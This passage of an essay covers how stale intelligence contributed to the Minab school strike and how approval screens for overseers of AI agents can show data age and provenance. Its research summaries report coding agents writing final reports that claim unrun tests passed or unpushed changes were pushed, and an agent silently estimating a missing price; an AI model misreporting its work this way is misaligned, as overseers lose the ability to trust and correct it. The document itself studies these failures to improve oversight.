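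The age of the pictures is less clear. Press reports say the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If the Post's analysis is right, a picture from 2019 should already have shown the entrances and the play area. Either the picture was older than the reports say, or nobody checked it for signs of a school. In the second case, even an accurate age label would not have helped, because the signs were already visible in the old picture.

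### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and strike planning. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

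A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though people may have had longer to check the school, since many worked at once and the entry was years old. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators had exceedingly little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

Reports differ on how AI was involved in choosing targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither report shows whether any AI system helped select the school.

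### Warnings about the age of the data

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July 2026 CNN report, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the platform staff used to prepare targets.

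An article by 袁 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, gives further details from CNN. Two databases, the older MIDB and the newer MARS, indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Under heavy pressure from their superiors, staff began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began, some by ten years.

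That order made military sense because a launcher can move within hours, and one that the first strike misses can fire back. But under the refresh rule, old records of buildings close to homes, shops or schools would also rank high, even if the buildings mattered little to the campaign. Hitting one that now holds a school would be a far greater loss than wasting a missile.

If CNN's sources are right, a more conspicuous age warning would have done little to help the commanders who bypassed the existing one. They had noticed it and presumably understood it, but they either lacked the time to recheck everything or chose not to. A general warning that a database is out of date, like a hospital alert that appears on every order, is correct but doesn't show which entries are dangerous.

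The reports do not describe what the warnings looked like. No public evidence shows whether the school's entry carried one, how it was worded, or whether the person who approved that target had it on the screen. The reviewer may have overlooked a label, dismissed an alert or never received either.

Press reports also say that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If they did, they may have assumed that an entry without a flag was current, which is a typical error of omission. This and CNN's account could both be true. Maven might have copied entries from the databases without their warnings, so people using Maven would not have seen them. That is conjecture, but warnings are easily lost when one system copies data from another, and a designer can test for this before anyone relies on the copy.

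### Human error or AI

Soon after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they said probably reflected a common and sometimes devastating human error in war. Semafor's sources also blamed people. According to Semafor, reviewers could have compared recent satellite pictures with older ones, but military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

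That last point is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of built-in warnings, unless the warnings never reached those reviewers. Later accounts also give the software a larger role. O'Connor mentions reports that blame a combination of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. However, former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely worked as programmed.

Both sides can be right about the facts. The database may have returned exactly what it contained, and Maven may have processed the entry correctly. People had left the entry unrevised, and people decided to go ahead. But people had also bought or built separate, unconnected systems for observations and targets, then used software that let them act on the targets much faster. "Human error" covers all of these decisions, so the term does little to identify what should change.

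The software's speed probably matters more than whether it counts as AI. A faulty entry that misleads one planner a month does limited harm, but a tool that turns entries into strikes within minutes can spread the error across a campaign before anyone finds it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that AI can speed up errors caused by unchecked assumptions. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

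### A date cannot replace a correction

If the school's entry had carried the clear and truthful label "Naval facility. Last verified 2013," a reviewer would have had reason to doubt the entry. To act on that doubt, the reviewer would have had to request newer pictures, compare them with the old ones and persuade someone to hold the target until the work was finished. Hundreds of other entries might have carried similar labels that morning.

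If the entry had read "Naval facility. Analyst reports a school here, 2019," the reviewer would have known what was wrong and where to look. Someone with time to check had already done much of the work years before the war. Checking is harder under time pressure, so a finished check becomes more useful as the deadline gets closer.

Keeping analysts' notes attached to target records can save a lot of time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a commander has 1,000 targets and rechecking each one takes two hours. Rechecking them all would take 2,000 hours of work, or 40 hours for a team of 50. If analysts have left notes questioning 30 of the targets, the team could recheck those in a little over an hour. Any army is likely to have far fewer specific doubts than old entries.

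However, a correction exists only if somebody has noticed the change. If no analyst had looked at Minab in 2019, the age of the entry would have been the only warning. Age labels warn operators of possible changes that nobody has noticed, while a system that showed only corrections would make every unexamined entry look sound.

### Making a correction follow the record

A correction can reach the people using a record only if the software can link it to that record. Directive 206 already requires each cited source to have an unambiguous identifier. If every copy of a record keeps that identifier, the software can show an analyst's note wherever the record appears. The analyst in 2019 would have needed a way to attach the note to the target entry, or the surveillance tool would have needed to match the two by location.

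When an analyst or a program draws a conclusion, the system should also store the identifiers of the records behind it. If the DIA later withdraws a report, the system can then list every assessment that used it. The W3C's provenance standard has terms for recording these links, for marking an item as a revision of an earlier one, and for recording when an item stops being valid.

An assessment may cite a discredited report only for a minor detail, so marking everything on that list as wrong would go too far. If only a person can tell whether the report was a relevant input, the assessment can carry a note such as "One source withdrawn, review pending" until someone has reviewed it.

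A single analyst's note may also be mistaken, and an adversary who learned that any doubt stopped an attack would have a reason to plant doubts. A useful system therefore needs a status between "valid" and "withdrawn". A visible "disputed" mark may be enough when the decision is reversible. But a strike on a building does permanent harm, and the building will usually still be there tomorrow, so a dispute over whether it is a school is a good reason to hold the order until someone resolves it.

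Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because the person who needs the correction may not be allowed to know who the source was or why an agency stopped trusting them. But the agency can still attach a warning without giving the reason. A warning such as "Do not use before calling this desk" reveals very little, and a reader of the Curveball reports could have acted on it.

The military may have the same difficulty with what it learned from Minab. Cohen's sources said that the US command for the region had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and that the two could not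 run at the same time. Even so, a commander choosing targets in July could have been relying on other entries with the same fault, without access to the account of how it had happened in Minab.

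## Designing approval screens for overseers of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a command that shuts down a computer. Before a risky step, the agent may have to send an approval request to an overseer, the person who approves, stops or corrects its actions. Like the staff who chose targets before the Minab strike, the overseer has little time and depends on records that other people made. But software can log every piece of data an agent reads, so the age and origin of those data are usually easier to recover.

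Suppose a company uses an agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent asks to switch off 14 "unused" servers. It calls them unused based on a usage log that ended 26 hours ago. It also used a record of which team owns each server, last confirmed 11 months ago. The overseer receives 40 requests an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each.

### How data go stale between reading and action

The program that collects the usage log stopped at 08:00 on Monday, and nobody noticed. The agent reads the log at 09:30 on Tuesday, compares it with other records and sends its request at 09:50. The overseer opens the request at 10:00 and approves it a minute later. The agent then waits for the evening maintenance period and switches the servers off at 18:00, when the log is 34 hours old. A label based on when the agent read the log would show 30 minutes when the overseer opens the request.

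An agent normally plans from what it has already read, and agents often misjudge when to look again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should check a fact again or answer from what it already had, given how much time had passed, and compared the agents' choices with the people's. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Newer models may do better.

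An agent can also retrieve an old fact even when it has a newer one. Many agents store facts in a searchable memory, which may hold several versions of the same fact. In the *StaleBench* (2026) tests, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, because a question matches the old and new versions about equally well.

Data keeps ageing after an action is approved. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied automatic approvals in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that distributes jobs among computers. They checked whether the verdict on each proposed action would still hold eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts had changed, including some refusals that would have become approvals. Of the actions that were acceptable when approved, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable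 eight steps later.

The approver in those simulations was software, but a person's approval can go out of date in the same way. Shraga and colleagues measure an approval's age from the observation it depends on, so the age includes time spent waiting for the verdict. A label that counted from the moment of approval would leave out most of the delay in the server example.

### Recording age and origin

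The simplest record is the tool-call log, in which the software running the agent stores each call, its time and its result. For the usage log, an entry might show that the agent sent a query at 09:30 on Tuesday and received rows up to 08:00 on Monday. Tuesday 09:30 is a processing time. The observation time, Monday 08:00, has to come from the data, here the last row, so the tool-call log will lack it if the data are undated.

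A list of calls does not show which data led to which conclusion, but the W3C's provenance model, PROV, can record this using entities, activities and agents. Entities include the usage log and the list of 14 servers, and activities include the comparison that produced the list. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for an activity. Links between these items record that the comparison used the usage log and the ownership record to generate the list. Software can follow the links back from the approval request to every input and find the oldest observation.

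PROV also has fields for an activity's start and end times and an entity's creation time, but a designer still has to choose the right one. If a nightly job copied the usage log at 02:00 on Tuesday, but the data in it ended at 08:00 on Monday, the label must still use the Monday time.

Many agents get their data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI programs to tools and data. Since June 2025, the protocol has had an optional field for the date when a resource was last modified, so the date may be missing. The documentation's examples are the time of the last activity in an open file and the time when somebody attached the resource. Neither is necessarily the time when the data was observed. If an administrator corrected a spelling mistake in the ownership record last week, the modification date would be a week old, though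 nobody has confirmed the owners for 11 months.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a test system in which an AI agent answers questions about a simulated company's software licences. The system records which source supplied each fact and when it last refreshed that source. Under the oldest-input rule, an answer is as old as the oldest source that contributed to it. However, a refresh time is only as reliable as the source it came from.

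### Why the label should come from the log

Asking an agent to include the age of the data in the summary it usually writes would be easy but risky, because these summaries can leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the tool-call logs in a collection of 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims about them.

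Some claims in the reports had no matching action, which is a bigger problem than low coverage, since any summary has to leave things out. According to one report, all tests passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. According to another, the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but it had never issued the command. Reports also resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, so an agent that planned to check the usage of 14 servers but got data for only 13 might report that it had checked all 14.

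The study covers only coding agents, and a language model helped match claims to actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that this model was too lenient towards the agents, so the true coverage may be lower still. They recommend linking each claim about a result to the action that verified it. On the server screen, the word "unused" would link to the usage query, and the software would calculate the age of the data from the query's result. Without that query, the screen could not show "unused" as a checked fact.

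### What people do with approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates do not prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's whole plans. People may look at plans more carefully, but plans may also need changes more often than single commands do.

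In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 40 requests an hour, the overseer in the server example would reach the fiftieth request after an hour and a quarter.

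An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so using both checks in sequence would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The danger was also visible in the commands themselves, whereas a request to switch off unused servers looks harmless and the danger lies in the data behind it.

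Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied approval requests with hidden problems. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the file's history shows what is wrong. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 960 decisions about requests like this. Half of the requests were unsafe.

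| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. After adjustment, the plausible range for its effect is from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statement did not help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. A real overseer would see far fewer unsafe requests than people in the study did, and might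 become less watchful.

More evidence can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a research interface that lets people edit an agent's plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

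In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each with links to the evidence. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% and 73%. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one, which is worrying, though the samples are tiny. Participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, more than twice the time the overseer has for the servers.

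Some studies come closer to testing a source label. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), people chose between security patches and then learned where the code supposedly came from. In more than 70% of cases, their explanations did not mention the source. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), people checked a language model's answers against the passages behind them and found long passages hard to interpret, even when the software had removed everything unnecessary. In *HANSEL* (2026), 14 people checked a web agent's answers with either interactive evidence or plain links to the sources.

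None of these experiments varied the age of the data or whether the screen showed it, and no published study of people overseeing agents appears to have done so. The design choices below are therefore inferences, mostly from cockpits and hospitals, with some support from tests on agents.

### Two screens for the same request

A poor screen for the server request might read:

> Switch off 14 unused servers? The agent checked usage and ownership and found that nobody needs them. Data retrieved 30 minutes ago. 5 sources.
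>
> Approve / Refuse

Every number on the screen is correct, but the agent wrote the explanation, the 30 minutes are counted from when the agent read the log, and a hurried reader may take the number of sources as a sign of quality.

Designers could improve the screen by replacing the single time with an accurate label for each source: the server list, the usage log, the ownership record, the price list and the backup schedule. If each label takes 10 seconds to read and interpret, all five take 50, leaving 40 seconds to consider the decision. Over an eight-hour shift of 320 requests, the overseer would spend almost four and a half hours reading labels.

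For a better screen, the software first asks the servers directly whether anyone has used them since the log ended. One ran a job this morning, another does not answer, and the other 12 have been idle. The screen then reads:

> Switch off 12 servers at 18:00 today?
>
> Owners last confirmed 11 months ago.
>
> Removed from the request: 1 server used this morning, 1 with unknown usage.
>
> Ask the owners first / Approve 12 / Refuse / All data ages and sources

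The software has resolved what it could, leaving the overseer with one doubt to consider and a button for acting on it. This version is untested too, and some of its parts are better justified than others.

### Showing one age and keeping the rest available

The screen shows the age of the ownership record because that record is the most likely to contain an error that matters. An idle server may be one that a team keeps for emergencies. If a new team took it over six months ago, a record from before then would name people who no longer know what it is for.

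A rough calculation supports the choice. Suppose each idle server has a 0.2% chance per day of coming back into use, and ownership changes at a rate of 15% a year. If the servers change independently, there is a 3% chance that at least one of the 14 has come back into use in 26 hours, and an 85% chance that at least one has changed hands in 11 months. These rates are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past records.

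The oldest input is not always the right one to show. In one test by Singh and colleagues, the contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. Prices were only 5 days old but caused all four errors from outdated data. They conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. The data were simulated, but calculating the chance of a sudden change between refreshes leads to the same conclusion.

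Choosing the relevant inputs is difficult because a log shows what the agent read, not what affected its conclusion. Hossain and colleagues' monitor treats everything that went into a file as part of the file's history, whether or not the agent used it. That is sensible for catching leaks of private data, but a label built this way would often show the age of irrelevant data. A designer can reduce the problem by listing in advance which facts each kind of action depends on. For switching off a server, these would be its recent use, its owner and whether it serves as a backup.

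Elapsed time is the better format for showing the age of data, although the evidence is one small laboratory experiment with students. The case for hiding routine ages until an overseer opens them is somewhat stronger. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them, and few people open citations. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because it took too much time or attention. Overseers may rarely open the hidden ages either, but investigators will need them after a mistake.

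### Reading the data again before acting

The best direct evidence supports fetching current data before the agent acts. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in which a fact changed after the agent had seen it. In one, the location of a clinic appointment changed before the agent confirmed the booking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It succeeded in two when the page showed a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and in 15 when the page also showed the current location.

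In another task, an agent had to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit changed. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten cases without help, perhaps because its instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten without help and nine of ten when the page showed the current policy. Telling an agent to check is unreliable, so the software should fetch the current value itself. These are small tests of agents in a simulated workplace, and they do not show that people would respond to a reminder the same way.

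Reading the same source again may not help. In the server example, the program that collects the usage log has stopped, so a second query would return the same rows with a new retrieval time. The software has to compare the observation times from both queries and, if they have not changed, find another source or report the failure.

The software also has to run a check at 18:00, just before it switches off the servers. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the state of the data when the approval was given. Each approval covers one execution and lapses if the target, the data or the plan changes, or if too much time passes. In the server example, if someone starts using one of the 12 servers at 15:00, the software would withdraw permission for that server and could still switch off the other 11.

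*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on, so that software can pass on relevant new information while the decision can still be changed. For example, if the payroll team replies at 16:00 that it needs one of the servers due to be shut down, the software would attach the reply to the pending shutdown as well as delivering it to someone's inbox. The tests behind this advice used artificial streams of decisions.

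### Blocking rarely and showing gaps

Blocking every request based on old data would soon become a nuisance, and the hospital trial of a hard stop shows that blocking can itself do harm. It makes more sense to block only when stale data could lead to serious harm that is hard to undo. Examples include deleting a test server's disks, or switching off a machine that may support a hospital ward, even if someone could restart it in five minutes. Switching off a test server for an evening usually doesn't carry that risk.

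If each of the 12 idle servers costs £5 a day to run and the owners need two days to answer, waiting costs £120. If a mistaken shutdown would cost £6,000, waiting is worth the cost if the chance of a mistake is above 2%. With the invented rates, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the servers has changed hands, so waiting is worthwhile if a shutdown would be a mistake in more than about one in 40 such cases. "Ask the owners first" is therefore a sensible default, though the overseer should be able to override it when the sums are this small.

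In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, two agents under attack carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without a block, and in 6 and 7 runs with one. Blocking also slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks they completed, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. But when part of the event record was missing and the software blocked everything it could not verify, the agent finished only 77% of legitimate tasks.

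That is a reason to show an unknown age to a person before blocking the action, unless the possible harm is serious. Leaving the age blank would hide the gap, just as the agent's estimate hid the missing ticket price in the aquarium task. No experiment has isolated the effect of the word "unknown", so the argument for marking gaps is mostly logical. However, one participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

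When an agent relies on the web, the age of its data will often be unknown. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tried to measure how often four AI search services answered from outdated copies of pages. Only Anthropic's service reported when it had fetched each page, and its answers were outdated for at least 20 of 90 pages. For the other three, the paper could not reliably distinguish outdated answers from wrong ones, and an overseer would have less time to try.

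### Reasons to doubt this design

Automatic refreshing may remove the overseer's reason to check the list. If the software removes every server that has come back into use, the list will usually be right, and the overseer will learn to approve it without looking. The overseer could then miss a failed refresh, as could pilots who had grown used to a regular delay. The better screen partly guards against this by showing that two of the 14 servers did not qualify, which gives the overseer reason to doubt the agent's judgement about the other 12.

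Here too, the screen needs to show whether the age check is running. Singh and colleagues counted how often the agent used data past their expiry date, and the count was zero both with and without scheduled refreshing. With refreshing, the software renewed the data in time, and the system made four errors from outdated data. Without it, the software never ran the expiry check, and the system made 45 such errors. A display that reported "0 expired items" would have looked equally reassuring in both cases.

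The age limits may also be wrong. Shraga and colleagues avoid a fixed limit by setting how long each approval lasts, dividing the distance from an unsafe value by the recent speed of change. If a network may lose at most 10% of its messages, now loses 6%, and the loss has been rising by 1 percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. In their simulations, this cut the share of approvals that went bad within eight steps from between 3.4% and 24.7% to at most 1.8%. Some of that gain may come from refusing more actions, and the method fails when the speed changes suddenly, as it would if a company reorganisation caused many changes of ownership at once.

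An age limit would not catch every weakness in the data. A usage log that covers only 30 days will make a server that prepares quarterly accounts look unused, even if the log ended a minute ago. The screen should then say "no use in the last 30 days" instead of "unused", so that the operator sees what the software checked and not a conclusion drawn from it.

The most serious objection is that showing overseers fewer requests may help them more than improving the labels. An overseer who had to judge only 10 of the 40 requests each hour would have six minutes for each, enough to read all five labels and call an owner. Anthropic makes a similar case for letting software approve routine commands. It reports that its automatic check also looks at the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working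 systems themselves.

This argument is strong for requests like the dangerous commands in the Anthropic experiment, which software caught far more often than people did. It is weaker for stale data, because an automatic check without access to the observation times would approve the same misleading request. The age records are therefore useful even if no person sees most of them. Software can use them to approve requests with fresh data, refresh old data where possible, and send a person only the cases it cannot resolve.

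Overseers can also do some of their work before any request arrives. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results afterwards. If a standing rule barred the agent from switching off any server whose owner has not replied, the overseer would never receive this request. Somebody would have to maintain the rule, but they could write it without a 90-second deadline.

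### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

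These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

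An agent that saves money on ordinary office servers would probably fall outside the high-risk category, but one that a company uses as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure could fall within it. Article 14 does not require an age label even for high-risk systems. However, an overseer can hardly interpret "unused" correctly without knowing that the log ended yesterday, and a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if the overseer did not have enough time to review the screen.

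## Testing whether the display changes decisions

An age label works if operators decide differently when the data are stale than when they are fresh, in otherwise identical cases. Clicks, eye movements, recall and screen preferences are easier to measure, but a label can score well on any of them without changing decisions.

### Clicks, eye movements, memory and preference

People can open a record without using it, and a design can increase clicks without improving decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after opening enough information to see that it was wrong. *Check the box!* describes an experiment with software that helped people shortlist job applicants. Participants who clicked less and opened fewer pages chose fewer of the right applicants. But when the researchers told some participants about errors in the system,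 those participants checked more on some measures and had a higher opinion of their decisions, but did not choose better applicants.

People can look straight at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for small lumps. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

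Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, had 19 intensive-care physicians prescribe drugs for a simulated patient before and after seeing advice from a fictional AI system. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but how much they looked at it did not predict how much the advice changed their prescriptions. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest link.

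Eye tracking is more useful for finding out why a label failed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) separated targets that people never looked at from those they looked at but did not recognise. If operators never look at an age label, the designer should move it or make it stand out. If they look at it and still accept stale data, the wording is more likely to be the problem.

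Operators' memory of a date is a poor guide to whether it affected their decisions, because they can remember a date they never used, or use one and then forget it. Asking operators the age of the first picture will also make them look for the age of the second, so testers should ask only after the last case. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, point out that once people know something extra might appear, they devote some attention to it.

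Operators may even prefer the less effective display. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice, and found a trade-off between how much people liked and trusted a system and how well they performed with it. The most popular label could therefore be the one that prompts the least checking.

Decisions are a better main measure. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a simulation in which physicians stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but did not stop all the unsafe advice. A test of an age label can likewise compare how often operators stop advice based on stale data and advice based on fresh data.

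### Building the test

Suppose pilots in a simulator use a program that checks their route for storms. It displays "route clear", and each pilot can accept the advice, reject it or ask for a new radar picture, which takes 10 seconds to arrive.

The first step is to build pairs of cases that differ only in the age of the data. In both versions, the picture shows a storm 10 nautical miles from the route, moving towards it at 40 knots, and the aircraft is 3 minutes from the point where the storm would cross. In the fresh version the picture is 1 minute old, so the storm will still be more than 7 nautical miles away when the aircraft passes. In the stale version the picture is 13 minutes old, and the storm will have reached the route. A pilot who accepts one and rejects the other must be responding to the age.

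No pilot should see both versions, because the second would look familiar. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) used a similar design with 83 airport security officers. They prepared 600 X-ray images of baggage, each with and without a weapon or bomb, and no officer saw both versions of the same image.

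The test should also include cases where an old picture is harmless. If the storm in the 13-minute-old picture is hardly moving, the route is still clear and the pilot should accept the advice. Without such cases, a pilot who rejected every picture more than 10 minutes old would get a perfect score but would turn down a lot of sound advice in real flying.

The next choice is how many cases should be stale. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, faced a similar choice when they gave 56 people with clinical training AI advice on chest X-rays. They made the advice wrong in 6 of 24 cases, because advice that was wrong half the time might have made participants distrust it from the start. They spread the wrong advice evenly over the session and did not tell participants how much to expect.

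The researchers then assign each pilot at random to one version of the display. One group sees no age label, a separate group sees each label under test, and another uses software that fetches a new picture before giving advice. Each pilot should keep the same display throughout, since someone who has seen a label in one case will look for it in the next. The time allowed can vary by case, such as 20 seconds for half the cases and 60 for the rest.

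The group without a label shows how many stale cases pilots would reject anyway. In the UCLA trial of repeat blood tests, for example, clinicians left about a third of the orders unsigned even without the alert.

The group with automatic refreshing helps test whether a label is the right remedy. These pilots will rarely see stale data, so the researchers should compare how often they decide correctly, and how long they take, with the other groups' results. The researchers should also make some refreshes fail, to test whether these pilots still notice when the data is old.

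For every case, the researchers record the decision, how long it took and whether the pilot asked for a new picture. A pilot who always asks for one will never act on stale data but will waste nearly 17 minutes on every 100 fresh cases. A label that causes many needless refreshes may do more harm than good.

### Separating sensitivity from caution

Suppose each group judges 100 stale and 100 fresh cases, with these invented results:

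| Display | Stale cases rejected | Fresh cases rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 30 | 22 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Label A | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Label B | 60 | 50 | 0.25 | −0.13 |

Both labels double the number of stale cases that pilots reject, but only label A makes pilots much better at telling stale data from fresh. Label B just makes them more suspicious of all data, fresh or stale.

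Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, puts numbers on this difference. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before they reject one, and a lower value means they reject more readily. If H is the share of stale cases rejected and F the share of fresh cases rejected,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

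Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.253 and 10% gives −1.282. For label A, d′ is 0.253 + 1.282, or about 1.53. For label B it is 0.253 − 0, or about 0.25, the same as with no label.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy alone can hide such differences. With label A, pilots get 150 of the 200 cases right. If a third label led them to reject 90 stale and 40 fresh cases, they would also get 150 right, and d′ would again be 1.53. But they would miss 10 stale cases instead of 40 and reject 40 fresh ones instead of 10.

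Which of these labels is better depends on what the errors cost and how common stale data are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI-assisted work. Applied to stale data, it becomes

β = (share fresh ÷ share stale) × (cost of rejecting fresh data ÷ cost of accepting stale data).

An operator should reject a case when the evidence is at least β times as likely with stale data as with fresh data. If 2% of cases are stale, fresh cases outnumber stale ones 49 to 1. If accepting a stale case is also 50 times as harmful as rejecting a fresh one, β is 49 × 1/50, or about 1. If half the cases in a test are stale, β is only 1/50, so pilots in the test should reject on far weaker evidence than they would need in service.

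If a pilot rejects all 10 stale cases, the z-score for that rate is infinite, so d′ needs a correction. The usual one adds half a case to the rejections and one to the total, which gives a rejection rate of 10.5/11, or 95%. Pooling pilots with different criteria makes them look less sensitive than they are. If half of them reject 60% of stale cases and 10% of fresh ones, and the other half reject 90% and 40%, each pilot has a d′ of 1.53. The pooled rates of 75% and 25% give a d′ of only 1.35.

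### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose a designer hopes that a new label will raise the share of stale cases that pilots reject from 40% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.6 and their average p̄ = 0.5, n is about 97 per group. This counts only stale cases, so any fresh cases are additional. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 388 stale cases per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

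The NASA simulator experiments had about 12 pilots per group, each making one decision at Richmond. With groups that small, a true difference of 40% versus 60% would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Finding no significant difference in such a study is therefore weak evidence that a label does nothing.

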